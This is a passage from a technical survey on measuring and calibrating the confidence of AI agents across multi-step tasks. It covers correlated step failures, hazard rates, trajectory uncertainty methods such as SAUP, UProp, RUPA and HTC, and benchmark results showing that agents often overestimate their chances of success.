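This arithmetic assumes that the agent never repairs a failure. Many agents retry a failed tool call, rephrase a search or change their plan. If an agent immediately notices and fixes half of its failures, the risk per step falls from 2% to 1%, and the 50-step task succeeds 61% of the time. If it fixes nine out of ten, the task succeeds 90% of the time.

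Lin and colleagues describe a model by Tran-Truong and Le that allows for recovery. The agent moves among a few temporary states, such as "on track" and "in trouble", until it reaches success or permanent failure. If the matrix $Q$ holds the probabilities of moving between temporary states, and $\mathbf b$ the probabilities of moving from each one straight to success, the chance of eventual success from each state is

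$$\mathbf r=(I-Q)^{-1}\mathbf b$$

Suppose an agent on track has a 10% chance of finishing at each step and a 5% chance of getting into trouble. At each step in trouble, it has a 50% chance of recovering and a 20% chance of failing for good, and otherwise it stays in trouble. The formula gives an agent on track an 87.5% chance of success, compared with 66.7% if trouble always meant failure. The model's accuracy depends on how well its states describe the agent's situation. Here, an agent that has been in trouble for ten steps gets the same chance of recovery as one that has just made its first mistake.

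### Steps that succeed or fail together

Even without repairs, multiplying well-calibrated step scores can give the wrong probability that the whole task succeeds. Lin and colleagues show this with a two-step task in which one flip of a fair coin decides both outcomes. In the first version, both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails. In the second, the first step succeeds only on heads and the second step only on tails. A confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for every step in both versions, so the product is always 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time in the first version and never in the second.

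For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$ between their outcomes, the exact probability that both succeed is

$$\Pr(\text{both succeed})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two steps each have a success rate of 0.9 and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both succeed is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.855, while multiplying the two rates gives 0.81. If the correlation is unknown, the probability could be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9. This range widens quickly as tasks get longer. A task with fifty steps that each succeed 98% of the time will succeed in 98% of runs if all the failures occur in the same runs, and in 0% if every run contains exactly one failure.

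An agent's steps probably tend to succeed or fail together, because a misread file or a wrong assumption affects every later step that relies on it. This correlation makes the product of the step confidences too low an estimate of success on the whole task. Overconfidence makes the product too high. Over 50 steps, an agent that reports 0.99 for steps that succeed 98% of the time gets a product of 0.61 instead of 0.36. Lin and colleagues found both errors in traces of real agents.

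If one unrepaired error ruins a task, correlated errors leave more runs successful than the same number of independent errors would, because they are concentrated in fewer runs. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) instead uses correlated errors to explain why agents failed more often on longer tasks. It analysed 23,392 attempts by ten models, including DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. Average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium-length ones, and for most of the models the drop was steeper than a constant risk per step predicts. The paper attributes the extra drop to correlated errors, since an agent that forms a wrong hypothesis tends to stick with it. A likelier explanation is that the longer tasks had harder steps. Success was also slightly higher on the very long tasks (52.1%) than on the long ones (50.5%), which suggests that the groups differed in more than length.

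### The product that is always correct

There is a correct way to multiply, which uses the chance that each step succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. With $Y_t=1$ for success at step $t$, the probability $R$ that all $T$ steps succeed is

$$R=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\Pr(Y_t=1\mid Y_1=\dots=Y_{t-1}=1)$$

By the chain rule of probability, the chance that every step succeeds is the product of each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. This holds however the steps depend on each other. In the two-step example, each step succeeds 90% of the time overall, but the second succeeds 95% of the time when the first has succeeded, so the chance that both succeed is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

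These conditional chances are hard to estimate late in a run, because only runs without an earlier failure provide evidence. Out of 1,000 runs with a 2% risk per step, about 372 reach step 50 without a failure, and about seven of those fail there. The resulting 2% estimate has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. A developer would also need to know that the first 49 steps succeeded, which is hard to confirm because some errors leave no visible trace.

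The ordinary success rate of a step is easier to measure, but it becomes a worse substitute as the run goes on. Let $p$ be a step's ordinary success rate, $q$ its success rate after a start without failures, and $F$ the probability of such a start. If $\rho$ is the correlation between success at that step and a failure-free start, a result by Lin and colleagues gives

$$q=p+\rho\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)(1-F)}{F}}$$

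Suppose a step succeeds in 90% of all runs ($p = 0.9$), and its success has a correlation of 0.2 with the run having had no earlier failures. If 90% of runs reach the step without a failure, the step's success rate among those runs, $q$, is 0.92. If only 36% do, $q$ is 0.98.

The hazard rate is the chance that an agent fails at the next step, given that it hasn't failed already. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a constant hazard rate could explain why agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. An agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, and it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long. Ord later concluded instead that hazard rates probably decline during a task.

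*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that success rates for tasks of different lengths cannot establish that an agent's risk of failure per step falls during a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% risk per step, and half are hard, with a 10% risk. The average risk at the first step is 5.5%. After 30 steps, about 95% of the runs that haven't failed are on easy tasks, so the average is 1.5%, although no task has become safer. The same success rates could even come from tasks whose risk rises as the agent proceeds.

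Running each task more than once provides some of the missing information. If the risk is constant within every task, and the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. If both runs succeed more often than this, the risk rises during the task. This test requires the first steps of a long task to be as easy as the same steps in a short one. Zhao checked this in four experiments with two open reasoning models, using generated tasks whose steps a program could grade. In all four, doubling the number of steps lowered average accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. The biggest factor appeared to be that the model had to pick items from longer lists in the prompt. A step success rate measured on short tasks may therefore be too high for long ones.

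### What counts as a successful step

All of these formulas depend on how the developer labels steps. The developer can label a step by whether it achieved its own goal, such as loading a table correctly, or by whether the task can still succeed after it, which Lin and colleagues call the survival convention.

In the coin example that never succeeds, the survival convention counts the first step as a failure whether the coin lands heads or tails. On heads, the first step achieves its local goal, but the second is already bound to fail. The first step's true success rate is therefore 0, so a confidence of 0.5 is miscalibrated. With survival labels, a task succeeds exactly when every step does, and a mistake that the agent can still repair counts as a success.

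Nobody can determine a survival label from the step alone, because it depends on everything the agent could do afterwards. A developer can approximate it by restarting the agent many times from the same point and recording how often it completes the task. That works for mathematics problems and for software in a test environment, but not after an agent has sent an email to a real customer.

### Combining step scores

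Oh and colleagues give a general formula for the uncertainty of a whole trajectory. It adds up the uncertainty of everything that the agent does and everything that comes back:

$$U(\text{trajectory})=U(E_0,O_0)+\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big[U(A_i\mid E_{i-1},O_{i-1})+U(O_i\mid A_i,E_i)\big]$$

Here $E_0$ is the task specification, $O_0$ is the user's first message, $A_i$ is the agent's action at turn $i$, and $O_i$ is the reply from the user or a tool. $E_i$ combines the record of the interaction with the state of outside systems. The measure $U$ is usually entropy or the negative logarithm of a probability. Many existing methods are simplified versions of this formula. They leave out the first message and the replies, then take the sum, maximum or weighted average of the uncertainty in the actions.

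The total uncertainty of a run measures how unpredictable the run is, not how likely it is to fail. An agent that picks at random between two equally good search queries adds one bit of uncertainty without making failure more likely. The uncertainty of replies to the agent is also hard to estimate. Oh and colleagues used the agent's model to estimate how predictable a simulated user's messages were, and its estimates differed markedly from those of the model that wrote the messages.

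Methods that use confidence instead of uncertainty usually combine the step scores into one number with a simple rule. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) evaluates agents using the minimum, the mean and the last score. The table shows the results of these three rules, and of multiplying the scores, for two invented runs.

| Rule | Five steps: 0.95, 0.95, 0.5, 0.95, 0.95 | Fifty steps at 0.98 | Assumption |
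|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.41 | 0.36 | Steps are independent and failures are permanent |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.98 | The weakest step decides the outcome |
| Mean | 0.86 | 0.98 | Strong steps make up for weak ones |
| Last score | 0.95 | 0.98 | The final score reflects all earlier problems |

If the scores are true success rates and failures are permanent, a task cannot succeed more often than its weakest step. The mean of 0.86 in the five-step run is higher than the lowest step score, so it can't be the task's probability of success. The mean may still be useful for ranking runs.

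Averaging also ignores what the agent learns. If an agent doesn't know which flight a user wants, asks, and gets a clear reply, the resolved doubt still counts in the average. In Oh and colleagues' customer-service tests, average uncertainty on the telecom tasks even fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones.

A weighted average can give more influence to steps where the agent seems to have gone astray. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, combine the uncertainty $U_i$ of each step with a weight $W_i$:

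$$U_{\text{agent}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_iU_i)^2}$$

Squaring makes large values count for more. Uncertainties of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.4, but the formula gives 0.49 with equal weights and 0.94 if the last step has a weight of 2. The weights come from two distances, which measure how far the run has drifted from the question and how poorly the latest result matches the action that produced it. A hidden Markov model, which infers unseen states from a sequence of measurements, uses these distances to estimate whether the agent is on the correct path, has deviated moderately or has strayed far.

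Zhao and colleagues tested SAUP on agents that answered questions using a search tool. The table shows AUROC on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. The single-step score is a length-normalized token score, and the other rows combine scores from all steps.

| Method | StrategyQA: Llama 3 8B / Llama 3 70B / GPT-4o | HotpotQA: Llama 3 8B / Llama 3 70B / GPT-4o |
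|---|---|---|
| Single-step score | 0.554 / 0.557 / 0.710 | 0.664 / 0.635 / 0.772 |
| Mean | 0.576 / 0.611 / 0.711 | 0.695 / 0.676 / 0.781 |
| Squared formula, equal weights | 0.584 / 0.629 / 0.723 | 0.717 / 0.728 / 0.782 |
| SAUP | 0.787 / 0.783 / 0.809 | 0.771 / 0.755 / 0.778 |

The weights helped greatly on StrategyQA, but for GPT-4o on HotpotQA a plain mean did slightly better. SAUP requires human labels of how far the agent had strayed at past steps. Those labels may not be worth collecting, because using the distances directly as weights gave AUROCs of 0.755, 0.809 and 0.806 on StrategyQA. Both versions depend on the uncertainty score for each step being sound. If an agent is confidently wrong at the decisive step, $U_i$ is low there, and only a very large weight could make up for it.

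### Tracing uncertainty to earlier steps

A step can look certain only because the agent has already committed to a guess. Suppose an agent is equally likely to open either of two reports, and then copies a sales figure from whichever one it opened. Copying involves no doubt, so a score for that step alone would be high. But the figure in the answer depends entirely on the first choice. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, separate the two parts. For a decision $y_t$ in a task $x$,

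$$H(y_t\mid x)=H(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1},x)+I(y_t;y_{1:t-1}\mid x)$$

The first term on the right is new uncertainty, which remains once the earlier decisions are fixed. The second is inherited uncertainty, which measures how much the current decision depends on earlier decisions that could have been different. If the two reports give different figures, the copying step has zero bits of new uncertainty and one bit of inherited uncertainty.

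Computing the inherited uncertainty exactly would require following every path the agent might have taken. UProp instead samples ten trajectories, with ten alternative decisions at each step. The more these alternatives differ from the decision the agent followed, the more uncertainty the next step inherits. A final correction prevents long runs from scoring as uncertain merely because they have more steps.

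Duan and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1-Nano, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemma-2-27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. On tasks in a Linux operating system, its average AUROC was 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best method that averaged ordinary step scores. On StrategyQA, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. Leaving out inherited uncertainty lowered AUROC on the Linux tasks by 0.044 to 0.067, depending on the model.

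UProp assumes that the same decisions always produce the same observations, but a live website may respond differently each time. It also assumes that similar decisions lead to similar next steps, and it measures similarity by comparing their text. Two commands that differ only in whether they read a file as separated by commas or semicolons are almost identical as text, yet one may load the table correctly and the other may garble it. UProp also takes a lot of computation, since ten trajectories of 20 steps, with ten samples at each step, require 2,000 generations.

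While UProp treats a run as a sequence, *From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a graph that links each step to the earlier ones it seems to depend on. Its method, RUPA, creates these links with simple rules. Similar text or tool calls indicate repetition, words such as "therefore" indicate that one step continues another, and an earlier error message or timeout creates a feedback link. Each type of link has a preset strength, which RUPA adjusts by how much that type varies across past runs and reduces by 20% for each step back beyond the first. Before the adjustment for type, an error message from three steps ago has a weight of 0.85 × 0.8² ≈ 0.54, compared with only 0.35 for the link to the immediately preceding step. RUPA uses these weights to average the uncertainty of the linked steps, combines that average with a running average of past uncertainty,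 and adds the result to the current step's own uncertainty.

Ma and colleagues compared RUPA with earlier methods on customer-service tasks, command-line work and general research questions. The table gives the average AUROC across the three. Tracer is another method that combines signals from a whole run.

| Model | SAUP | UProp | Tracer | RUPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.595 | 0.588 | 0.608 | 0.656 |
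| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.608 | 0.595 | 0.629 | 0.645 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.761 | 0.721 | 0.743 | 0.780 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.842 | 0.836 | 0.823 | 0.861 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.520 | 0.567 | 0.525 | 0.577 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.670 | 0.669 | 0.694 | 0.718 |

RUPA had the best average for every model, but it led the runner-up by 0.010 to 0.048, much less than the differences between models. UProp did better on the customer-service tasks with GPT-OSS-120B, scoring 0.716 to RUPA's 0.577. Ma and colleagues also had to write their own versions of SAUP and UProp. By default, they used three samples for methods that rely on repeated sampling, while UProp normally uses ten.

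The links seem to matter, since replacing them with random ones lowered RUPA's AUROC from 0.718 to 0.681 with MiniMax-M2.7. The scores could also guide an agent's choices. When Qwen3.5-27B proposed several actions at each step of the command-line tasks and took the one with the lowest RUPA score, it completed 21.3% of the tasks, compared with 10.5% when it chose at random. However, RUPA uses word matching and text similarity to find dependencies, so it will miss an early mistake that later steps rely on without mentioning it.

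### Learning from finished runs

SAUP, UProp and RUPA produce scores that rank runs by risk, but a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of success or failure. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) estimates the probability of success from past runs with known outcomes. Its method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), turns the token probabilities of a whole run into 48 numbers. These describe how confidence changes from step to step, how much it varies within a step, what it was at the beginning and end, and how long the run and its steps were. A logistic model combines the numbers into one probability. One version also penalizes large weights and sets many of them to zero, which reduces the risk of fitting noise when there are only a few hundred labelled runs.

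HTC learns from the final outcome, so it doesn't rely on steps being independent or failures being permanent. Zhang and colleagues tested it on agents using GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, two GPT-OSS models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. The table shows ECE, then AUROC, on short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and very difficult expert questions (HLE). The HTC figures are for the version that drops features.

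| Method | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.121 / 0.655 | 0.454 / 0.593 | 0.656 / 0.614 |
| Last-step token confidence, temperature-scaled | 0.071 / 0.698 | 0.139 / 0.610 | 0.436 / 0.628 |
| Whole-run token confidence, temperature-scaled | 0.077 / 0.691 | 0.136 / 0.643 | 0.433 / 0.570 |
| HTC | 0.068 / 0.752 | 0.102 / 0.706 | 0.031 / 0.644 |

The most striking result, the ECE of 0.031 on HLE, is weaker evidence for HTC than it seems. Agents failed most of these questions, and temperature scaling can normally lower a high score towards 0.5 but not below it, so the scaled baselines probably could not match the true success rate. HTC was only slightly better at telling successes from failures on HLE, with an AUROC of 0.644 against 0.628. The improvement on GPQA is more convincing because both ECE and AUROC improved clearly over scores that had already been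 corrected.

HTC requires token probabilities and labelled runs that resemble the new ones. Zhang and colleagues also trained a general version on several datasets and tested it on GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks that was not in its training data. This version had the lowest ECE of the methods they compared, which suggests that some warning signs carry over between kinds of task.

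## How well do confidence scores predict whether an agent will succeed?

No confidence score yet predicts an agent's success reliably across models and tasks. An agent's assessment of its own work, or the agreement between repeated runs, can separate successes from failures with an AUROC above 0.85 on some tasks but does worse than chance on others. Scores from the middle of a run usually predict success much less accurately than scores from the end, and late in a run agents tend to overestimate their chances.

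### Scores for finished runs

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) is the broadest comparison of confidence scores for tool-using agents. It tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 on 200 tasks from BFCL-v4, a test of tool calls over several turns, and 278 tasks from τ²-bench, in which the agent serves a simulated customer of a shop (114 tasks), an airline (50) or a telecom company (114). Each model did every task once with the least possible randomness, as the reference run, and three more times with some randomness. Bouchard and Chauhan judged the scores by how well they predicted whether the reference run succeeded.

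The token-probability scores cover only the tokens of each action and take the first, last, lowest or mean value over the turns. For self-assessment, the model reads the transcript up to its last action and gives either P(True) or a stated probability of success. The remaining scores measure how far the three extra runs agree with the reference run. Action-set consistency compares the kinds of action that the runs contain. If $S$ is the set of kinds in the reference run and $S_j$ the set in extra run $j$, then with $m$ extra runs

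$$\text{ASC}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{|S\cap S_j|}{|S\cup S_j|}$$

Suppose the reference run looks up an order, cancels it and messages the customer, while another run only looks up the order and messages the customer. The runs share two of three kinds of action, so their similarity is 2/3. The measure ignores the sequence, repetition and details of actions, so an agent that uses the same kinds of action but cancels a different order every time still scores 1.

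Trajectory-equivalence rate is the share of extra runs judged to reach the same outcome as the reference run. If two of the three extra runs match, the rate is 2/3. A separate language model (here a small Gemini model) judges from the transcripts alone whether the outcomes match, not whether they are correct. Bouchard and Chauhan checked its judgments against the final state of the database for 1,365 pairs of runs. Of the pairs it labeled equivalent, 88% were in fact equivalent, and it found 93% of all equivalent pairs.

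The table gives the cost and AUROC of each kind of score. The mean AUROC is across the combinations of model and task set, using the best score of that kind in each.

| Kind of score | Extra cost per task | Mean AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | None | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| Self-assessment | One model call | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement between actions | Three runs | 0.705 | 0.849 |
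| Agreement between final messages | Three runs and six comparisons by a small model | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| Trajectory-equivalence rate | Three runs and three calls to the judge | 0.686 | 0.868 |

Picking the best score after seeing the results favours the kinds with many versions. Token probability had a dozen versions and still came next to last, while trajectory-equivalence rate had only one. Self-assessment looks like the best value, since it nearly matches agreement between actions at a fraction of the cost. The judge costs only about $0.002 per task, so almost all the expense of the agreement scores comes from running the agent three more times. Lin and colleagues note that repeating a run that sends a message or deletes a file changes the environment, so these extra runs may not be possible outside a test environment.

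The results behind these averages varied widely between tasks. On BFCL-v4, P(True) had an AUROC between 0.746 and 0.852 for all five models. On the airline tasks, it ranged from 0.225 to 0.659. Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both completed 74% of the airline tasks, but P(True) had an AUROC of 0.356 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.659 for MiniMax-M3. Trajectory-equivalence rate scored 0.868 for Qwen3.5-9B on the airline tasks but 0.342 for GPT-4o-mini on the telecom tasks.

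If a score's AUROC is below 0.5, using it to stop the lowest-scoring runs would work worse than stopping runs at random. Of the 240 token-probability results, 91 were below 0.5, and 21 of those had 95% confidence intervals entirely below 0.5. Reversing the score would not fix this, because whether higher scores go with success or failure changes from task to task. For GPT-4o-mini, the lowest length-normalized token probability in a run had an AUROC of 0.72 on the shop tasks and 0.24 on the telecom tasks.

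Agreement scores, like semantic entropy, miss mistakes that an agent repeats. Across τ²-bench, the judge found the same outcome in 95% of pairs of runs where both succeeded, 40% where both failed, and 22% where only one succeeded. On the 50 airline tasks, Qwen2.5-7B failed all four runs of 31 tasks, and its action-set consistency had an AUROC of only 0.22, where chance is 0.5.

Most rankings of one score above another are uncertain. The 95% intervals typically extend about 0.10 on either side of the AUROC, and about 0.17 where fewer than 20 runs had the rarer outcome. On the airline tasks, the best agreement score had a higher AUROC than the best self-assessment score for every model, but the difference was clearly above zero only for Qwen3.5-9B (0.868 versus 0.430).

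The expected calibration error of agents' self-assessments, which measures the average gap between confidence and actual success rate, varied widely, from 0.050 to 0.560. Matsnev found that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate on simulated shopping and household tasks, and concluded that developers can use the confidence scores for ranking but must recalibrate them before treating them as probabilities.

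### Predictions during a run

All the scores in that comparison come too late to save a failing run. *Last Step Matters* measures how early a warning could come. It tests five open models, from Qwen3.5-27B to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6, as research agents with tools for searching and for reading web pages. The agents answered questions with hard-to-find answers from BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, and expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They could make up to 80 tool calls per attempt and stated their confidence at every step.

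At the last step, agents' stated confidence predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.85, ranging from 0.744 to 0.921 across the fifteen combinations of model and question set. Halfway through a run, neither stated confidence nor any token-probability score averaged more than 0.60, and even 90% of the way through, all were below 0.70. Combining five signals in a trained classifier didn't help.

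The study attributes this to agents often switching from one line of search to another, because confidence in an abandoned line has little to do with the final answer. On BrowseComp, 87% of runs contained at least one switch, and the average was 8.5 per run. The correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 before the last switch and was between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, since an agent that has made its last switch is also closer to an answer it can check.

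Final stated confidence predicted success better here than self-assessment usually did in Bouchard and Chauhan's tests. For the two models with a full comparison, it also beat ten measures of agreement among eight runs on both sets of browsing questions. This may be because a research agent can compare its answer with the clues in the question, while a customer-service agent may have broken a company rule or changed the wrong record without any sign of it in the transcript.

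Lin and colleagues propose trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE) to test calibration during a run. At chosen checkpoints in each run, the agent estimates the probability that the whole task will succeed. TC-ECE pairs each estimate with the run's final outcome, pools the pairs from all checkpoints, and computes ECE as usual.

Pooling confidence scores from different checkpoints can hide errors. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts and states a confidence of 0.6 at every checkpoint. All 100 runs reach the checkpoint at step 1, and 70 of them go on to succeed. Fifty runs are still going at the checkpoint at step 10, and 20 of those succeed. The pooled success rate is 90 out of 150, or 0.6, so the scores look accurate even though they were too low at step 1 and too high at step 10.

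| Checkpoint | Estimates | Stated confidence | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Step 10 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| Both together | 150 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

The pooled TC-ECE is zero even though the agent is overconfident by 20 percentage points at the stage where a warning would be useful. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the signed gap (confidence minus success rate) at each step.

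The tests covered four models. Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 HotpotQA questions in at most six steps, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same questions. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation, in 512 and 416 runs respectively, each up to 50 steps long. All four models became more overconfident as runs went on. Qwen2.5-32B's gap rose from −0.166 at the first step to +0.320 at the sixth, although its pooled TC-ECE was a modest 0.125. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's gap rose from −0.117 over the first ten steps to +0.420 over the last ten, and Llama's rose from +0.301 to +0.832. Gemini was overconfident at every step, and its gap rose from +0.245 early on to +0.608 later, though the second figure comes from only 13 checkpoints.

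Part of this drift occurs because easy tasks finish early, so the runs still going at step 40 are mostly on hard ones. An agent that doesn't lower its confidence accordingly becomes overconfident. The number of steps taken so far is therefore a useful predictor of success. Lin and colleagues fitted a simple model that predicts success from the step number alone and compared it with the agents' own estimates. The table gives TC-ECE, then AUROC.

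| Model and task | Stated chance of task success | Product of step confidences | Step number alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 / 0.591 | 0.084 / 0.630 | 0.046 / 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 / 0.533 | 0.193 / 0.732 | 0.021 / 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 / 0.293 | 0.093 / 0.662 | 0.009 / 0.768 |

In ALFWorld, the step number was clearly better on both measures than the agents' stated chance of success. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B's stated confidence ranked runs slightly better than the step number did, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Gemini's stated confidence also ranked runs better than the step number did, and that difference remained significant. Gemini's runs averaged only 2.7 steps, so the step number carried almost no information (AUROC 0.495), but Gemini's TC-ECE of 0.248 was still far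 worse than the baseline's.

The calibration comparison somewhat favors the baseline because, unlike the agents, it learned from past outcomes. Recalibrating the agents' confidence scores with isotonic regression on past runs cut TC-ECE to 0.028 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.008 for Qwen3.5-9B. But it left Qwen3.5-9B's AUROC at 0.549 and barely reduced Qwen2.5-32B's late overconfidence, which was still +0.414 at step six. For Llama, the correction assigned roughly the average success rate to every checkpoint.

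Both models were underconfident about single steps, although they were overconfident about the task late in the run. Lin and colleagues counted a step as correct if it took the agent no further from the goal, which they could check because ALFWorld has a built-in planner that can work out how many actions remain. The models still stated confidence of about 0.85 at their first wrong step, which came on average about a third of the way through a run for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth for Llama. The agents recovered from the error in about six out of ten of these runs, but fewer than one in ten of all runs with an error succeeded, largely because the detour had used up too many of the 50 steps.

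Lin and colleagues also measured how overconfidence affects the result when step scores are multiplied. Qwen2.5-32B answered chains of four unrelated mathematics questions in one conversation. The product of its stated confidences averaged 0.84, but it got all four answers right in only 42% of chains. Multiplying its true success rates would have given 0.37, so nearly all of the error came from overconfidence about single answers rather than dependence between them.

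### Confidence in a hidden fact

Some systems let an agent act alone when its stated confidence is high and call in a person when it is low. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) tested the assumption behind this approach with a chess variant. Each player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece, and capturing the royal piece wins the game. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for which enemy piece was royal, and the game log recorded which piece actually was.

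Over 80 games, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% chance of being royal, and only one of them was (0 of 22 in one batch and 1 of 40 in the other). Over all its captures, the model's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.145. Giving every enemy piece the same probability would have scored 0.020.

A well-calibrated model would have stated low confidence, since a low hit rate was hard to avoid. Pieces that are easy to capture are less likely to be royal, and against this opponent even a program with access to the game's internal state could not reliably do better than assigning equal probabilities. The result may also be due more to this model than to hidden information. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst calibrated by a wide margin.

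The other models in Joshi's study did better, but on very few captures. GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14 high-confidence captures, Gemini 3 Flash in 7 of 24, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8 (95% interval 21% to 79%). With a larger output limit, Gemini 3 Flash was right in 4 of 10.

The stated probabilities often seemed to have little to do with the move the model chose. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 91 captures after naming at least two candidates for the royal piece, and in 74% of them it took a piece it had not named. In one game it gave two squares a 70% and a 20% chance of holding the royal piece, then captured a piece on a third square for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece happened to be royal, so the model won, and a test that recorded only wins would have counted the game as a success.

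### Tests of stronger models

Tests from autumn 2026 cover some much stronger models, though in less detail. *AgentTime* (2026) asks coding agents to predict their own scores on ProgramBench, which grades programs with hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by an average of 20 percentage points, and their predictions bore little relation to how well they did on each task. A second version asked for the prediction in a separate turn after the work was done. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, predicting scores in the mid-90s for several runs that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. For example, it predicted 86% for two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

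*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited agents that answer questions. GPT-5.6 Sol placed almost all its answers in the top confidence band. Its stated confidence in these answers averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of them were right. A 90% confidence threshold would let through nearly all of its wrong answers. Claude Fable 5's confidence varied more and was close to calibrated, although it was mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

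Confidence estimates made before a task starts could help decide which tasks to give to a stronger model. *Blind Spots* (2026) had models read only the descriptions of command-line tasks and then estimate their chance of solving them. All of the models were overconfident. On two sets of tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41.

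Larger models were usually better calibrated in *ConfidenceBench* too. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores of the 15 models, at 0.103 each. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, which a model would get by guessing and stating 25% confidence. But good calibration on single questions may not carry over to agent tasks, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident at every step in Lin and colleagues' HotpotQA test.

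Overconfidence is common in capable models but not universal, and Opus 5 is an exception. These tests use different tasks and different ways of eliciting confidence, so they aren't a sound basis for ranking developers. Their results also may not hold for later models.

### What can mislead a test of confidence

Agents often take longer on tasks they fail, so a score that falls as a run gets longer can appear to predict failure. Bouchard and Chauhan tried using the number of turns or tool calls as a predictor, with lower counts predicting success. For three of the five models on the airline tasks, one of these counts had a higher AUROC than any confidence score. With Qwen2.5-7B, the number of tool calls had an AUROC of 0.72, while the best confidence score had 0.585. These gaps could be due to chance because there were only 50 tasks, but a developer should check that a confidence score adds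 information beyond a simple count.

The step count must also be available to the agent when confidence is estimated. When Lin and colleagues added the run's final length to their HotpotQA baseline, its AUROC rose from 0.562 to 0.645. But the final length partly reveals the result, since 77% of runs that ended after three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the six-step limit.

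Differences in difficulty between tasks can mislead in a similar way. Suppose an agent attempts equally many easy and hard tasks, states 0.9 confidence on the easy ones and 0.3 on the hard ones, and succeeds at exactly those rates. Its confidence has an AUROC of 0.81 but can't distinguish a good attempt at a task from a bad one. Such confidence scores can help decide which tasks to hand to a person, but not when to restart an attempt. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* separates the ability to recognize bad attempts from the ability to recognize hard tasks by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, at the same step. This precaution seems necessary because, for Qwen2.5-7B agents in three simulated environments, step number and output length alone predicted success with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.86.

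Small groups make calibration error look larger than it is. If an agent correctly states 0.5 for each of five runs, the observed success rate can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The gap between stated confidence and observed success rate then averages about 0.19, even though the agent has made no error. Splitting results by step creates many small groups. In a simulation by Lin and colleagues, a perfectly calibrated predictor's expected calibration error (ECE) at its worst step was typically 2.2 times its ECE across all steps pooled together. The signed gap is less affected because chance errors in opposite directions tend to cancel.

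A large number of tasks doesn't guarantee a precise AUROC either. GPT-OSS-20B succeeded on only 10 of the 200 BFCL-v4 tasks, so moving one success from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 0.10. Taking more checkpoints from the same runs doesn't solve this, because all checkpoints in a run share its outcome. The 954 checkpoints in the Qwen2.5-32B test come from 300 runs, and Lin and colleagues compute their intervals by resampling whole runs.

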